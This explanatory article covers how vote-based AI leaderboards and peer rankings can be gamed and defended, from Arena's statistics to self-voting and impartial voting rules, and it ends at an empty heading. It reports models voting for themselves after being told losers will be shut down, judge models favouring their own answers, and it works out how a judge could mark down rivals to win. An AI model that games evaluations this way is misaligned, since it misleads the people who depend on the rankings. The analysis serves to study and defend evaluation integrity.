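# How Vote-Based AI Leaderboards Can Be Gamed, and What Defends Them

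## How votes become a ranking, and why the ranking can drift from capability

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, usually the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many leaderboards are based on tests with an answer key, such as exam questions or programming tasks that a computer can mark. Others are based on votes. People pick the better of different models' answers, and a statistical procedure turns thousands of these picks into a ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the best-known vote-based leaderboard, argues against trusting answer keys because a fixed set of questions leaks into training data over time and much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer.

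A vote records what a voter liked, while readers of the leaderboard mostly want to know what a model can do. Voters prefer the more capable model often enough to make the ranking informative. But once a high rank is worth money, companies gain from winning votes even in ways that have little to do with capability. How well a leaderboard resists this depends a good deal on who votes and what they vote on.

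### Who votes, and on what

On an arena, people vote on answers from two unnamed models. On the platform now called Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types any prompt and two models answer side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. Each comparison is called a battle. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the ranking. In the early version, Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations in which the name of a model or its maker appeared. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Arena now counts more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

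In a peer ranking the ranked models are also the judges. The simplest kind has every model answer the same prompts and then has every model grade every answer, which gives a square grid of scores. Write $s_{ij}$ for the average score that model $i$ gives to model $j$. The diagonal of the grid holds the self-votes, the scores $s_{ii}$ that models give to their own answers. A model's peer score leaves its own opinion out:

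$$\text{peer score of } j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij}$$

Other peer rankings put several models into one conversation. The models discuss a question, or argue over which of them is best, and then each votes for one participant. Each model is a candidate, a voter and a campaigner, so its rank can depend as much on what it says to the other voters as on how well it solves problems.

A single vote also counts for far more in a panel of five models, where it is a fifth of the total, than on Arena, where each model collects thousands of votes from visitors. An ordinary visitor has no stake in who wins, but we can't assume the same of a model grading its competitors. So a finding about people's votes does not automatically hold for models' votes, or vice versa.

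### From votes to scores

Counting wins would not be enough to rank models on an arena, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. It gives each competitor one strength, written $\xi$, and ties the chance of a win to the difference between two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

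When two strengths are equal, the predicted probability of winning is one half. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The formula uses only differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predictions, and the choice of zero point is a convention.

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the score calculation has to correct for this. Chiang and colleagues divide each battle's contribution by the probability that the site would serve that pair, so a pair shown ten times as often as another has no more influence on the scores. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains Arena's current rules, describes sampling of public models as typically uniform, with adjustments, and keeps a reweighting step to correct for uneven sampling.

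Strengths of 0.3 or 1.1 mean little to most readers, so leaderboards stretch them onto the Elo scale known from chess. The conversion multiplies $\xi$ by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adds a constant to put the numbers in a familiar range. In these units, with $R$ for the Arena score:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

When a model rated 1500 faces a model rated 1400, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.562. The higher-rated model's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.562, or 64%. The same formula can convert a win rate into a rating gap. If one model wins 64 of 100 battles against another, the natural log of the odds 64/36 is 0.575, and multiplying that by 173.7 gives a gap of 100 points. A 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means 91%. A 10-point lead means 51.4%, which no user would notice in practice.

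Arena still uses the Elo scale, but not the Elo rating method, which updates scores after each game. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* dates the switch to Bradley–Terry to December 2023 and describes a University of Michigan study comparing ranking methods. The researchers fed the same crowdsourced votes to four methods, which produced different rankings, and checked those rankings against votes they had held back. Elo depended heavily on a setting for how far one result moves a score. That setting makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for an AI model, which stays the same between releases. Bradley–Terry has no such setting, but it was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, so a new model with few battles could look too strong. Glicko, a rating method used in e-sports, tended to give the most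 consistent results. Arena's published code includes a reweighting that LMArena presents as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly. This roughly addresses the problem the study found with Bradley–Terry, though the study does not show how well it works.

### Confidence intervals and the rank spread

Every score has a margin of error because a different few thousand visitors would have voted slightly differently. Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval around each score. For a model with $n$ battles against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error of $\xi$ is roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 votes, the minimum at which Arena lists a model, that is 0.063, or 11 points on the Elo scale, and the 95% interval runs about 22 points either way. Halving the interval requires four times as many votes, and narrowing it to 5 points either way requires more than 18,000.

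Many models at the top of a leaderboard sit closer together than that. Arena therefore reports two things side by side. The raw rank is the position by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions that the intervals leave open:

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- worst possible rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end

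Four invented models show how it works.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1492–1508 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1495 | 1489–1501 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1480 | 1470–1490 | 3 | 2–3 |
| D | 1450 | 1445–1455 | 4 | 4 |

B might be first because no interval lies entirely above its own. It might also be third because A and C both have upper ends above 1489. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this generous standard, A and C are tied because both could be second, even though their intervals do not touch.

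The range of plausible ranks for a model can be very wide. When Chiang and colleagues replayed some 213,000 early votes, GPT-4-Turbo was clearly first, but the open model Vicuna-33B could have ranked anywhere from 7th to 25th.

A confidence interval covers only the error from chance variation in which voters and prompts were included. A thousand votes for an appealing but wrong answer narrow the interval as much as a thousand votes for a correct one, and fake votes narrow it too. The published margin of error therefore doesn't reveal most of the problems a vote-based ranking can have.

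### What a vote measures

A vote on Arena records which of two answers a visitor preferred, on a prompt they chose. The Arena score averages these preferences over the prompts that visitors happen to bring. Readers tend to treat the score as a measure of the model's capability, meaning how reliably it gets tasks right. For example, Midha (2025), a partner at a firm that invested in the company, writes in *Investing in LMArena* that laboratories that need to know whether their latest model "actually works" release it there.

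Chiang and colleagues compared visitors' votes with more careful judgments of the same answers. They drew a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers again without seeing the models' names. The students spent three to five minutes per battle checking facts with a search engine. The visitors' votes agreed with the students' in 73% to 83% of cases, while two students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

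That is decent agreement, but the errors do not cancel out. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the visitors' votes and 87% to 89% of the votes of the students who had checked the facts. On the Elo scale, those are leads of about 250 points with the visitors and 330 to 370 with the students. The weaker model gained roughly 100 points from mistakes that the visitors didn't notice. These models date from 2023, and their errors were often easy to find, so visitors may not judge the answers of much stronger models as well.

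The mix of prompts matters at least as much. The same paper compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python and 53% on movie recommendations. Those win rates correspond to gaps of nearly 600 and about 23 Elo points. The exact figures deserve little weight, because each topic had only 30 prompts and the judge came from GPT-4's own family, but the contrast is too large to be noise. A single Arena score combines results across topics in proportion to how often visitors ask about each one. Chiang and colleagues expected those visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and noted that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

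The ranking is still useful, because preference is worth measuring in its own right, particularly for a product meant to please its users. Problems start when someone tries to raise a model's score without improving the model.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, using $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the measure that stands in for it. On a leaderboard, $G$ is capability and $M$ is the Arena score, the peer score or the number of votes. The Goodhart distortion is the gap that opens between $M$ and $G$ under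 pressure.

Regressional Goodhart occurs even when nobody cheats. Suppose $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $M$ is the measured score and $G$ is the quality it is meant to measure. Choosing the model with the highest $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's $G$ is on average lower than its $M$. For example, suppose the true strengths of a group of models vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 11 points, and each model has 1,000 votes, giving a standard error of 11 points. On average, half of any model's lead over the group average is luck and would disappear in a fresh set of votes. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. A developer can still make it worse by testing many private variants under code names and releasing the one with the best score.

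Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes $M$ into a range where its old relation to $G$ no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Votes might similarly track correctness well while models make mistakes that any visitor can spot, then stop tracking it once visitors can no longer check the leading models' answers.

In causal Goodhart, somebody raises $M$ by changing something that does not affect $G$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when developers optimise a language model against an automated stand-in for human judgement, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. A developer who pads a model's answers to win battles is likewise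 trying to raise $M$ without improving $G$.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party that has its own aims and knows how the ranker keeps score. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly legendary story of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. On a leaderboard, the second party could be a company that buys fake votes for its own model. In a peer ranking, it can be one of the ranked models. The 2022 study did not expect adversarial effects in its own experiments because its models were too weak for such strategies, but it cautioned that its results might stop holding once models became capable of them.

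Real cases rarely fit under one heading. In April 2025 Meta had an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the platform later called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and faulted Meta for not making that clearer. Tuning for preference causes a model to win more votes, so Meta did not need to fake anything, but the leaderboard created the incentive to tune, as in the cobra story.

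El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Long tails favour the harmful outcome. They do not apply this result to leaderboards, but it suggests that the many small quirks in people's taste are less of a concern than any rare trick that wins a large share of votes, because a hard enough search for rank will find the trick. Nobody has measured whether the discrepancy between votes and AI models' capability has long tails.

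### What a high rank is worth

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that Goodhart effects grow with the effort that goes into optimising the measure. It therefore matters how much anyone stands to gain from a better rank. In 2023, when Arena was a student project at Berkeley, a better rank brought mostly prestige. That changed quickly. The project became a company, announced a $100 million seed round in May 2025, and that September started selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million and dropped "LM" from its name.

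Revenue grew even faster than the funding. The company's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, put annualised revenue at over $30 million in December 2025, and Arena's *$100M in eight months* put it at over $100 million by the end of June 2026. Annualised figures scale up revenue from a short period. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reported that the chief executive acknowledged that customers pay by consumption, so the income is not recurring. The company still raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

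Those sums show the leaderboard's value to its owner, but the value of a place on it to a laboratory is harder to measure. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as the de facto public leaderboard for leading language models, with influence on funding, launches and publicity. The January press release lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. The evidence for its influence on corporate buyers is thinner and comes from LMArena itself, which wrote when announcing its January funding that enterprises need to know which models perform best for them. No figure exists for how many contracts or customers a higher rank brings in. Still, laboratories test unreleased models on Arena, sometimes several versions of one model, and few would bother if the results did not matter to them.

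Arena's business also puts it in an awkward position, because its paying customers include the companies it ranks. Its policy is to share conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help improve those models. Developers can use this data to learn what users need and also what wins votes, and outsiders can't easily tell these uses apart. However, Arena has published the code that computes the ranking and releases part of its voting data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on that part. This would reveal manipulation of the calculation, but not whether the votes reward capability.

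The reward for ranking first is also out of proportion to the difference in quality needed to get there. Raw ranks have no ties, so when several models have similar scores, a lead of 10 points can separate first place from third. A 10-point lead means winning 51 or 52 battles in 100 instead of 50. A developer who cannot build a better model in time for a launch might still find a way to gain an extra vote or two in every hundred.

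## Votes that models cast for themselves, and what removing them changes

In a peer ranking, a model can gain a vote by voting for itself. Whoever runs the ranking can delete all the self-votes and count again. How much this changes the results depends largely on whether the models pick a single winner or score every answer.

### Peer Arena's two ratings

Peer Arena, a small independent project by Oddbit, puts five language models into one conversation. The instructions, shown in Oddbit's *Game 8df236fb*, include each model's own name, the names of the other four, and a warning that only one will survive while the others will be "deprecated and shut down". Each model speaks five times, in the same order every round, and then votes in secret for itself or another model.

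The models have no task to solve. In that game, which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won, they spent most of the discussion planning a joint system of AI models, and each described the part it would play. When they voted, they could judge how the others presented themselves but had no finished work to check.

Oddbit calculates a "peer" rating from all the votes, including self-votes, and a "humble" rating without the self-votes. Its "peer" rating therefore differs from a peer score, which leaves self-votes out. Oddbit's profiles of *gpt-5.2*, *gpt-5.1* and *claude-haiku-4.5* show that removing self-votes affected the three models' ratings differently in games where the models could see each other's names.

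| Model | Games | Self-vote rate | Rating with self-votes | Rating without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70 | 66% | 1691 (2nd) | 1621 (3rd) | −70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 82% | 1687 (3rd) | 1335 (8th) | −352 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 25% | 1439 (7th) | 1435 (6th) | −4 |

A model that picked one of the five names at random would vote for itself 20% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic, was close to that rate, and the recount barely affected it. GPT-5.2, from OpenAI, lost 352 points. The five other models that voted for it most often gave it 43 votes in 55 games, but it also gave itself about 45. GPT-5.1 voted for itself in two games out of three and still stayed in the top three. So we can't tell from a high self-vote rate alone how much of a model's rank depends on self-votes.

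Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the rating that includes self-votes, with 1699 points. Mordi, writing for the website AIgazine, reports that it won 21 of 65 games and had a self-vote rate of 11%. That is about seven self-votes, which cannot have contributed much to its rating. Limitless' *Testing AI Morality in Competitive Social Games*, a podcast episode about the project, reports that Claude models held three of the top four places once self-votes were removed. Both sources are second-hand, but their figures fit Oddbit's own, in which GPT-5.1 is third.

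These results come from only 298 games among 17 models, by Limitless's count, or about 88 per model, split between a version with names shown and one with names hidden. Even on the generous assumption that each of GPT-5.2's 55 games is worth four independent battles, and if the ratings follow the Elo scale, the 95% interval would be about 46 points either way. The 12-point gap between first and third place is therefore too small to rank those models reliably, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 352 points.

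### PeerRank's grid of scores

In PeerRank, which appeared in February 2026 and is now titled *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), models score answers instead of voting for a survivor. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, 420 in total, on facts, reasoning, current events, creative writing and practical advice. Every model answered every question in at most 200 words, then scored every answer from 1 to 10, with instructions to put correctness first. Without the self-scores, that makes 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 scores. The ranking uses a round of judging in which the answers came in random order and without names.

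The models scored their own answers too, but only so that the researchers could measure self bias. With $s_{jj}$ for the self-score and $P_j$ for the peer score:

$$\text{self bias of } j = s_{jj} - P_j$$

Most of the 12 models scored their own answers higher than the other models did (a positive self bias), but several scored them about the same or lower. The peer scores were also the better guide to accuracy on a test with an answer key.

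The models also wrote the questions, so they could have favoured themselves by asking ones they were good at answering. Margalit and colleagues compared each model's peer scores on its own questions and on the other models' questions. On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions, though Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower. There was little tailoring because the models often wrote the same questions. Six of the 12 set the same puzzle about machines and widgets, five asked for the capital of Australia, and merging duplicates and paraphrases leaves 346 distinct tasks.

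Caura, the company where Margalit and Avram work, ran the same procedure in July 2026 with five newer models and 100 questions. It published the results in *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026), which also advertises one of its products but gives the self bias of every model. The last column of the table below shows the average with the self-score included.

| Model | Peer score | Score for itself | Self bias | Average with self-score |
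|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.87 | 9.15 | +0.28 | 8.93 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.17 | 8.65 | +0.48 | 8.27 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.11 | 8.64 | +0.53 | 8.22 |
| GPT-5.6 | 7.98 | 9.29 | +1.32 | 8.24 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.64 | 6.09 | −0.55 | 6.53 |

GPT-5.6 gave its own answers an average score of 9.29, higher than the winner received from its peers, although the answers were anonymous. Grok 4.5 received the lowest score from its peers and gave itself an even lower one.

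It would be too quick to read these gaps as favouritism. Margalit and colleagues warn that self bias mixes several things, including how strict a judge is with everyone. In the July run GPT-5.6 was the most generous judge, with an average of 8.29 for the other four models, and Opus 5 the harshest, with 7.40. Suppose that each judge adds a fixed amount $c_i$ to all its scores, positive for a generous judge and negative for a harsh one, so that without any favouritism

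$$s_{ij} = q_j + c_i$$

where $q_j$ is the quality of model $j$'s answers and the $c_i$ sum to zero. Solving for the two judges gives about +0.37 for GPT-5.6 and −0.35 for Opus 5. If they had treated their own answers like everyone else's, both would have given themselves about 8.44. GPT-5.6 exceeded that by 0.85 points and Opus 5 by 0.71. On this reckoning the two models favoured themselves to a similar degree, and Opus 5's small self bias comes mostly from being strict with everybody. Real judges are unlikely to be off by exactly the same amount on every answer, so the second decimals deserve no trust.

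### What one self-vote is worth

Leaving the self-score in would have changed the July ranking by one place, with GPT-5.6 passing Fable 5. The general formula is short. With $K$ judges, one of them the model itself, the average that includes the self-score is

$$\frac{(K-1)\,P_j + s_{jj}}{K} = P_j + \frac{s_{jj} - P_j}{K}$$

One self-score therefore raises a model's average by its self bias divided by the number of judges. For GPT-5.6, that is 1.32/5, or 0.26 points. With PeerRank's original 12 judges, the same bias would add only 0.11 points, which could reorder only models with nearly equal scores.

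A vote for a single winner is far more sensitive to self-preference. In a five-model game, one self-vote is a fifth of the ballots, even if the model prefers itself only slightly. With five ballots and five candidates, the average candidate receives one vote, so a single self-vote equals the average total.

Self-voting has an even larger effect on the chance of winning. If five models know nothing about each other, and each votes at random for one of the other four, with ties settled by a random draw, each wins 20% of the time. If model A then votes for itself while the others vote as before, each of the other four still votes for A with a probability of 1/4.

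- With two or more outside votes (probability 67/256), A has at least three of the five ballots and wins.
- With one outside vote (108/256), A has two ballots and wins 69% of the time, counting its share of the draws.
- With no outside vote (81/256), A can win only if all five models have one vote each and the draw goes its way, which happens about 2% of the time.

Together these come to 56%. A single self-vote nearly triples A's chance of winning if no other model votes for itself. If all five models vote for themselves, each gets one vote, so A has no advantage and the ballots contain no information.

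The 56% figure shows why self-votes can decide a contest in which support is spread thinly, but it is not a forecast for Peer Arena, because no real panel votes at random. When a ranking has to rely on a small panel, collecting scores works better than collecting single votes, and dropping the self-scores improves it further.

Dropping self-votes has a small side effect, because a slightly different panel then scores each model. A harsh judge lowers every model's score except its own. Assuming each judge's strictness is fixed, this raised Opus 5's peer score by about 0.09 points and lowered GPT-5.6's by the same amount, which is more than the 0.06-point gap between second and third place. The remedy is to correct for each judge's strictness as well. When Margalit and colleagues tried two such corrections on their 12 models, the top five stayed in order and no model moved more than two places.

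Deleting a self-vote also doesn't transfer it to a rival that might have received it. GPT-5.2 cast at most ten of its 55 ballots for other models, while Opus 4.5 cast about 58 of its 65 for others. So even in the "humble" rating, a model that always votes for itself helps its competitors less than they help it.

### Knowing whose answer it is

The self-votes in Peer Arena and the self bias in PeerRank come from different situations. A model in Peer Arena can identify itself among the candidates, has just read that losing means being shut down, and is allowed to vote for itself. Voting for itself is sensible under those instructions and need not involve misjudging the other candidates. GPT-5.2's 82% is therefore evidence of how it responds to that prompt, but weak evidence of whether it would score its own essay too generously among unsigned ones.

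A name alone can lead a model to favour itself, even with no prize at stake. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used word-association tests and found that models tended to prefer the name of the model they identified as at the time. The preference changed with that identity, so a ranker could presumably strengthen or redirect it with a line in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that its main experiments cannot distinguish a built-in preference from a model playing an assigned role.

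Removing names should prevent this kind of favouritism, but favouritism based on names cannot explain why GPT-5.6 rated its own unsigned answers so highly. There are several possible explanations, and research from 2025 and 2026 has made some progress in telling them apart.

### Real quality, or poor judging

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments from outside models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known answers and counted a preference as harmful only when the judge chose its own wrong answer. It found that harmful self-preference persisted, particularly on questions the judge had itself answered incorrectly.

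That pattern suggests a duller explanation than favouritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may be unable to recognise the correct solution, and would then be fooled by anyone's wrong answer, including its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control that the earlier experiments lacked. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it over a better answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

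$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for own bad answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's bad answer})$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the judge Qwen2.5-72B had a 62% chance of voting for its own wrong answers and about a 43% chance of voting for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference, about 19 points, is related to the answer being its own. Without the second figure as a control, the 62% would look like a severe bias.

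Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference varied between models, and Qwen2.5-72B was one of the worse cases. On MMLU, the remainder rose with every step up in size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 points for the smallest model to 19 for the largest, though the estimate for the largest rests on 50 questions because the larger models made so few mistakes. For open-ended tasks, the control also depends on other language models to judge which answer was worse.

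Most of what older studies called self-preference was weak judging, which a better judge would fix. The rest seems to be real favouritism, and the trend with model size gives some reason to expect it in the strongest models. The judges in this experiment were mostly open models far weaker than those in PeerRank's July run, so the experiment cannot show how much of GPT-5.6's gap is favouritism.

### Does a model recognise its own text?

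The best-known explanation for the remainder is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* and argued that recognition causes the preference. Later work found the same association on other tasks. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) examined about 6,700 cases in which a judge compared its own wrong answer with a correct one, and found a correlation of 0.63 between recognising its own answer and preferring it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges check answers against a list of requirements, which leaves less room for taste, but still found self-preference. On programming tasks, the preference was much stronger for outputs that a judge identified as its own.

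Other results do not fit this account well. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'. On the reading-comprehension questions that Mahbub and Feng had used, two of the three judges showed no self-preference either. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and they mostly could not tell, even when given a complete list of the possible authors.

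These findings are compatible if a judge's claim to have written an answer is often a guess based on whether it agrees with the answer. Agreement may make a judge more likely both to claim an answer and to vote for it, which would produce a correlation without any recognition. The experiments that split a judge's outputs by its own guess about authorship cannot rule this out. A reader's comment on a forum version of the 2024 paper describes a similar mechanism. To mark an answer, a judge in effect solves the question itself and checks whether the results match, and two runs of the same model match more often than runs of different models. The judge then favours its own answers without recognising them.

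Familiar style could work in the same way. One measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model, as the model's own text usually is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. So familiarity may explain nearly all of the self-preference on health questions but leave much of it unexplained on programming tasks. According to Żatuchin's summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

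Żatuchin also provides the clearest example of a test that found no clear self-preference. In the experiment, five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the model descriptions, so the results form a grid like PeerRank's, with each model's judgments of its own text on the diagonal. Over 21,828 choices, a model picked its own text 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6) than expected from each writer's general appeal and each judge's general tendency to choose model-written text. The experiment was large enough to detect a 5-point preference almost every time. The models shared a strong preference for model-written text, whichever model had written it.

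In an older experiment, four models had to answer questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The same analysis of that experiment found a 15-point preference for the judge's own passage. Żatuchin points out that such a passage also restates what the judge already believes. The product descriptions were all based on the same facts, so the judge's beliefs could add little to the preference there. Together, the two results suggest that judges prefer their own text mainly because they agree with it, rather than because they recognise it, although the older result comes from a very small grid.

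### What is left after the recount

The right remedy depends on why judges favor their own answers. Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise authorship with small wording changes, which should help if judges respond to their own style but not if they respond to their own beliefs. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that letting a judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Using the stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently and seemed to make the Qwen judges worse.

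Deleting the self-scores takes less work than any of these and works whatever the cause, but only for the judge's own answers. If GPT-5.6 scores an answer highly because it makes the same mistake itself, any other judge that makes that mistake will also score the answer highly, and that judge's score stays in the average. In a ranking of 12 models, a judge without its self-score also still scores its 11 competitors on every question, and it can improve its own position by scoring them low.

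## Marking down rivals, and voting rules that remove the incentive

In a ranking of 12 models, each peer score is an average over 11 judges. If one judge gives a rival's answers 1 where it would honestly have given 9, the rival's peer score falls by 8/11, or about 0.73 points. In general, when one of $K$ models takes $d$ points off a rival,

$$\text{drop in the rival's peer score} = \frac{d}{K-1}$$

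Small panels are more exposed. In Caura's five-model July run, the same false 1 would have cost a rival 2 points, but a much smaller markdown would have changed the order. GPT-5.6 came fourth, 0.19 points behind Kimi K3 and 0.13 behind Claude Fable 5. It would have come second if it had scored Kimi K3 0.8 points lower and Fable 5 0.6 points lower. Overtaking the winner, Claude Opus 5, would have required a cut of about 3.6 points, which anyone comparing the judges' scores would notice. GPT-5.6 was the most generous of the five judges, and there is no sign that it tried any of this.

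A dishonest judge also has more room to lower a rival than to raise itself. On a scale of 1 to 10, an answer that deserves an 8 can gain at most 2 points from its author's vote but lose up to 7 from a competitor's.

Correcting for each judge's strictness stops a judge from gaining by taking 3 points off every rival, because the correction adds those points back. Marking down one close rival still works. If a judge takes 8 points off one of its 11 competitors, the average score it gives falls by only 0.73, and after the correction the rival is still about 0.66 points worse off. Using the median of each competitor's 11 scores instead of the average would limit the damage more, because one false score can move a median only as far as the next honest score. Even then, a judge gains a little from scoring falsely when the race is close.

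Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that models can still mark down their rivals when self-scores are dropped. They describe their 12 models as prompted evaluators rather than strategic ones, and suggest borrowing rules from the theory of impartial selection if developers start training models to do well in peer rankings.

### Rules under which a vote cannot help the voter

A model can gain by voting dishonestly even when no model votes for itself. Suppose six models each vote for one other model. B, C and D vote for A, A and E vote for B, and F votes for C. A wins with three votes, ahead of B with two and C with one. If B had voted for D instead of its honest choice, A, then A and B would have tied with two votes each, and B would have had an even chance of winning a random draw.

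B would have no such reason under an impartial rule. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, define impartiality for a group whose members choose one or more winners from among themselves, where each member cares only about being chosen. A rule is impartial if changing only member $i$'s ballot never changes $i$'s chance of winning.

A voting rule is impartial if no model can change its own result by changing its vote. Drawing a name from a hat is impartial, but it ignores the votes. Picking a popular model is harder. Without a lottery, no impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has even one vote whenever some model has one. Suppose two models vote for each other and the rule picks the first. If the second withdraws its vote, its own result must not change, so the first still wins, although it has no votes and the second has one.

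Alon and colleagues prove with a short counting argument that this problem persists in larger groups and when the rule picks many winners. Suppose a rule without a lottery always picks $k$ of $n$ models, where $k$ is less than $n$. When nobody votes, the rule leaves out at least one model, Z. The proof uses only the $2^{n-1}$ sets of ballots in which each of the other models either votes for Z or abstains.

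- In all but the empty set, Z is the only model with any votes, so a minimally sensible rule has to pick it. That makes $2^{n-1}-1$ picks, an odd number.
- Any other model must get the same result whether it votes for Z or abstains. The sets of ballots in which it wins therefore come in pairs, so the rule picks it an even number of times.
- The total number of picks is therefore odd. But the rule picks $k$ models every time, which makes $k \cdot 2^{n-1}$ picks, an even number.

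So no such rule exists. The argument assumes that voters may abstain, which some peer rankings don't allow. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied the case where everyone must nominate exactly one other person. They found that an impartial rule without a lottery must sometimes give the prize to somebody with no nominations, or deny it to somebody whom everyone else nominated.

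### The partition rule on six models

A lottery gets around the impossibility. Alon and colleagues split the group at random into two halves, ignore all votes within each half, and let one half choose a winner from the other. They assign each member by a coin toss, but an equal split is easier to follow. With the six models above:

1. Draw three models at random to form a jury. The other three are the candidates.
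2. Discard the candidates' votes.
3. The candidate with the most votes from the jury wins, and a random draw settles ties.

If C, D and E form the jury, A gets two votes and B one, so A wins. If A, C and E form the jury, A can't win, and B wins. The rule is impartial because only jurors' votes count, and jurors can't win.

This rule makes the result less accurate. Across all 20 possible juries, A wins only 42% of the time. It cannot win in the half of the draws that put it on the jury, and it can lose in others because too many of its supporters are candidates. In 12% of cases the winner is D, E or F, though nobody voted for them.

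Alon and colleagues prove that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular member. The most popular member is a candidate half the time, and when it is, on average half of its supporters are on the jury. The winner must have at least that many jury votes. In the example, the winner averages 2.03 votes out of a possible 3, so the typical result is much better than the guarantee.

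### The permutation rule

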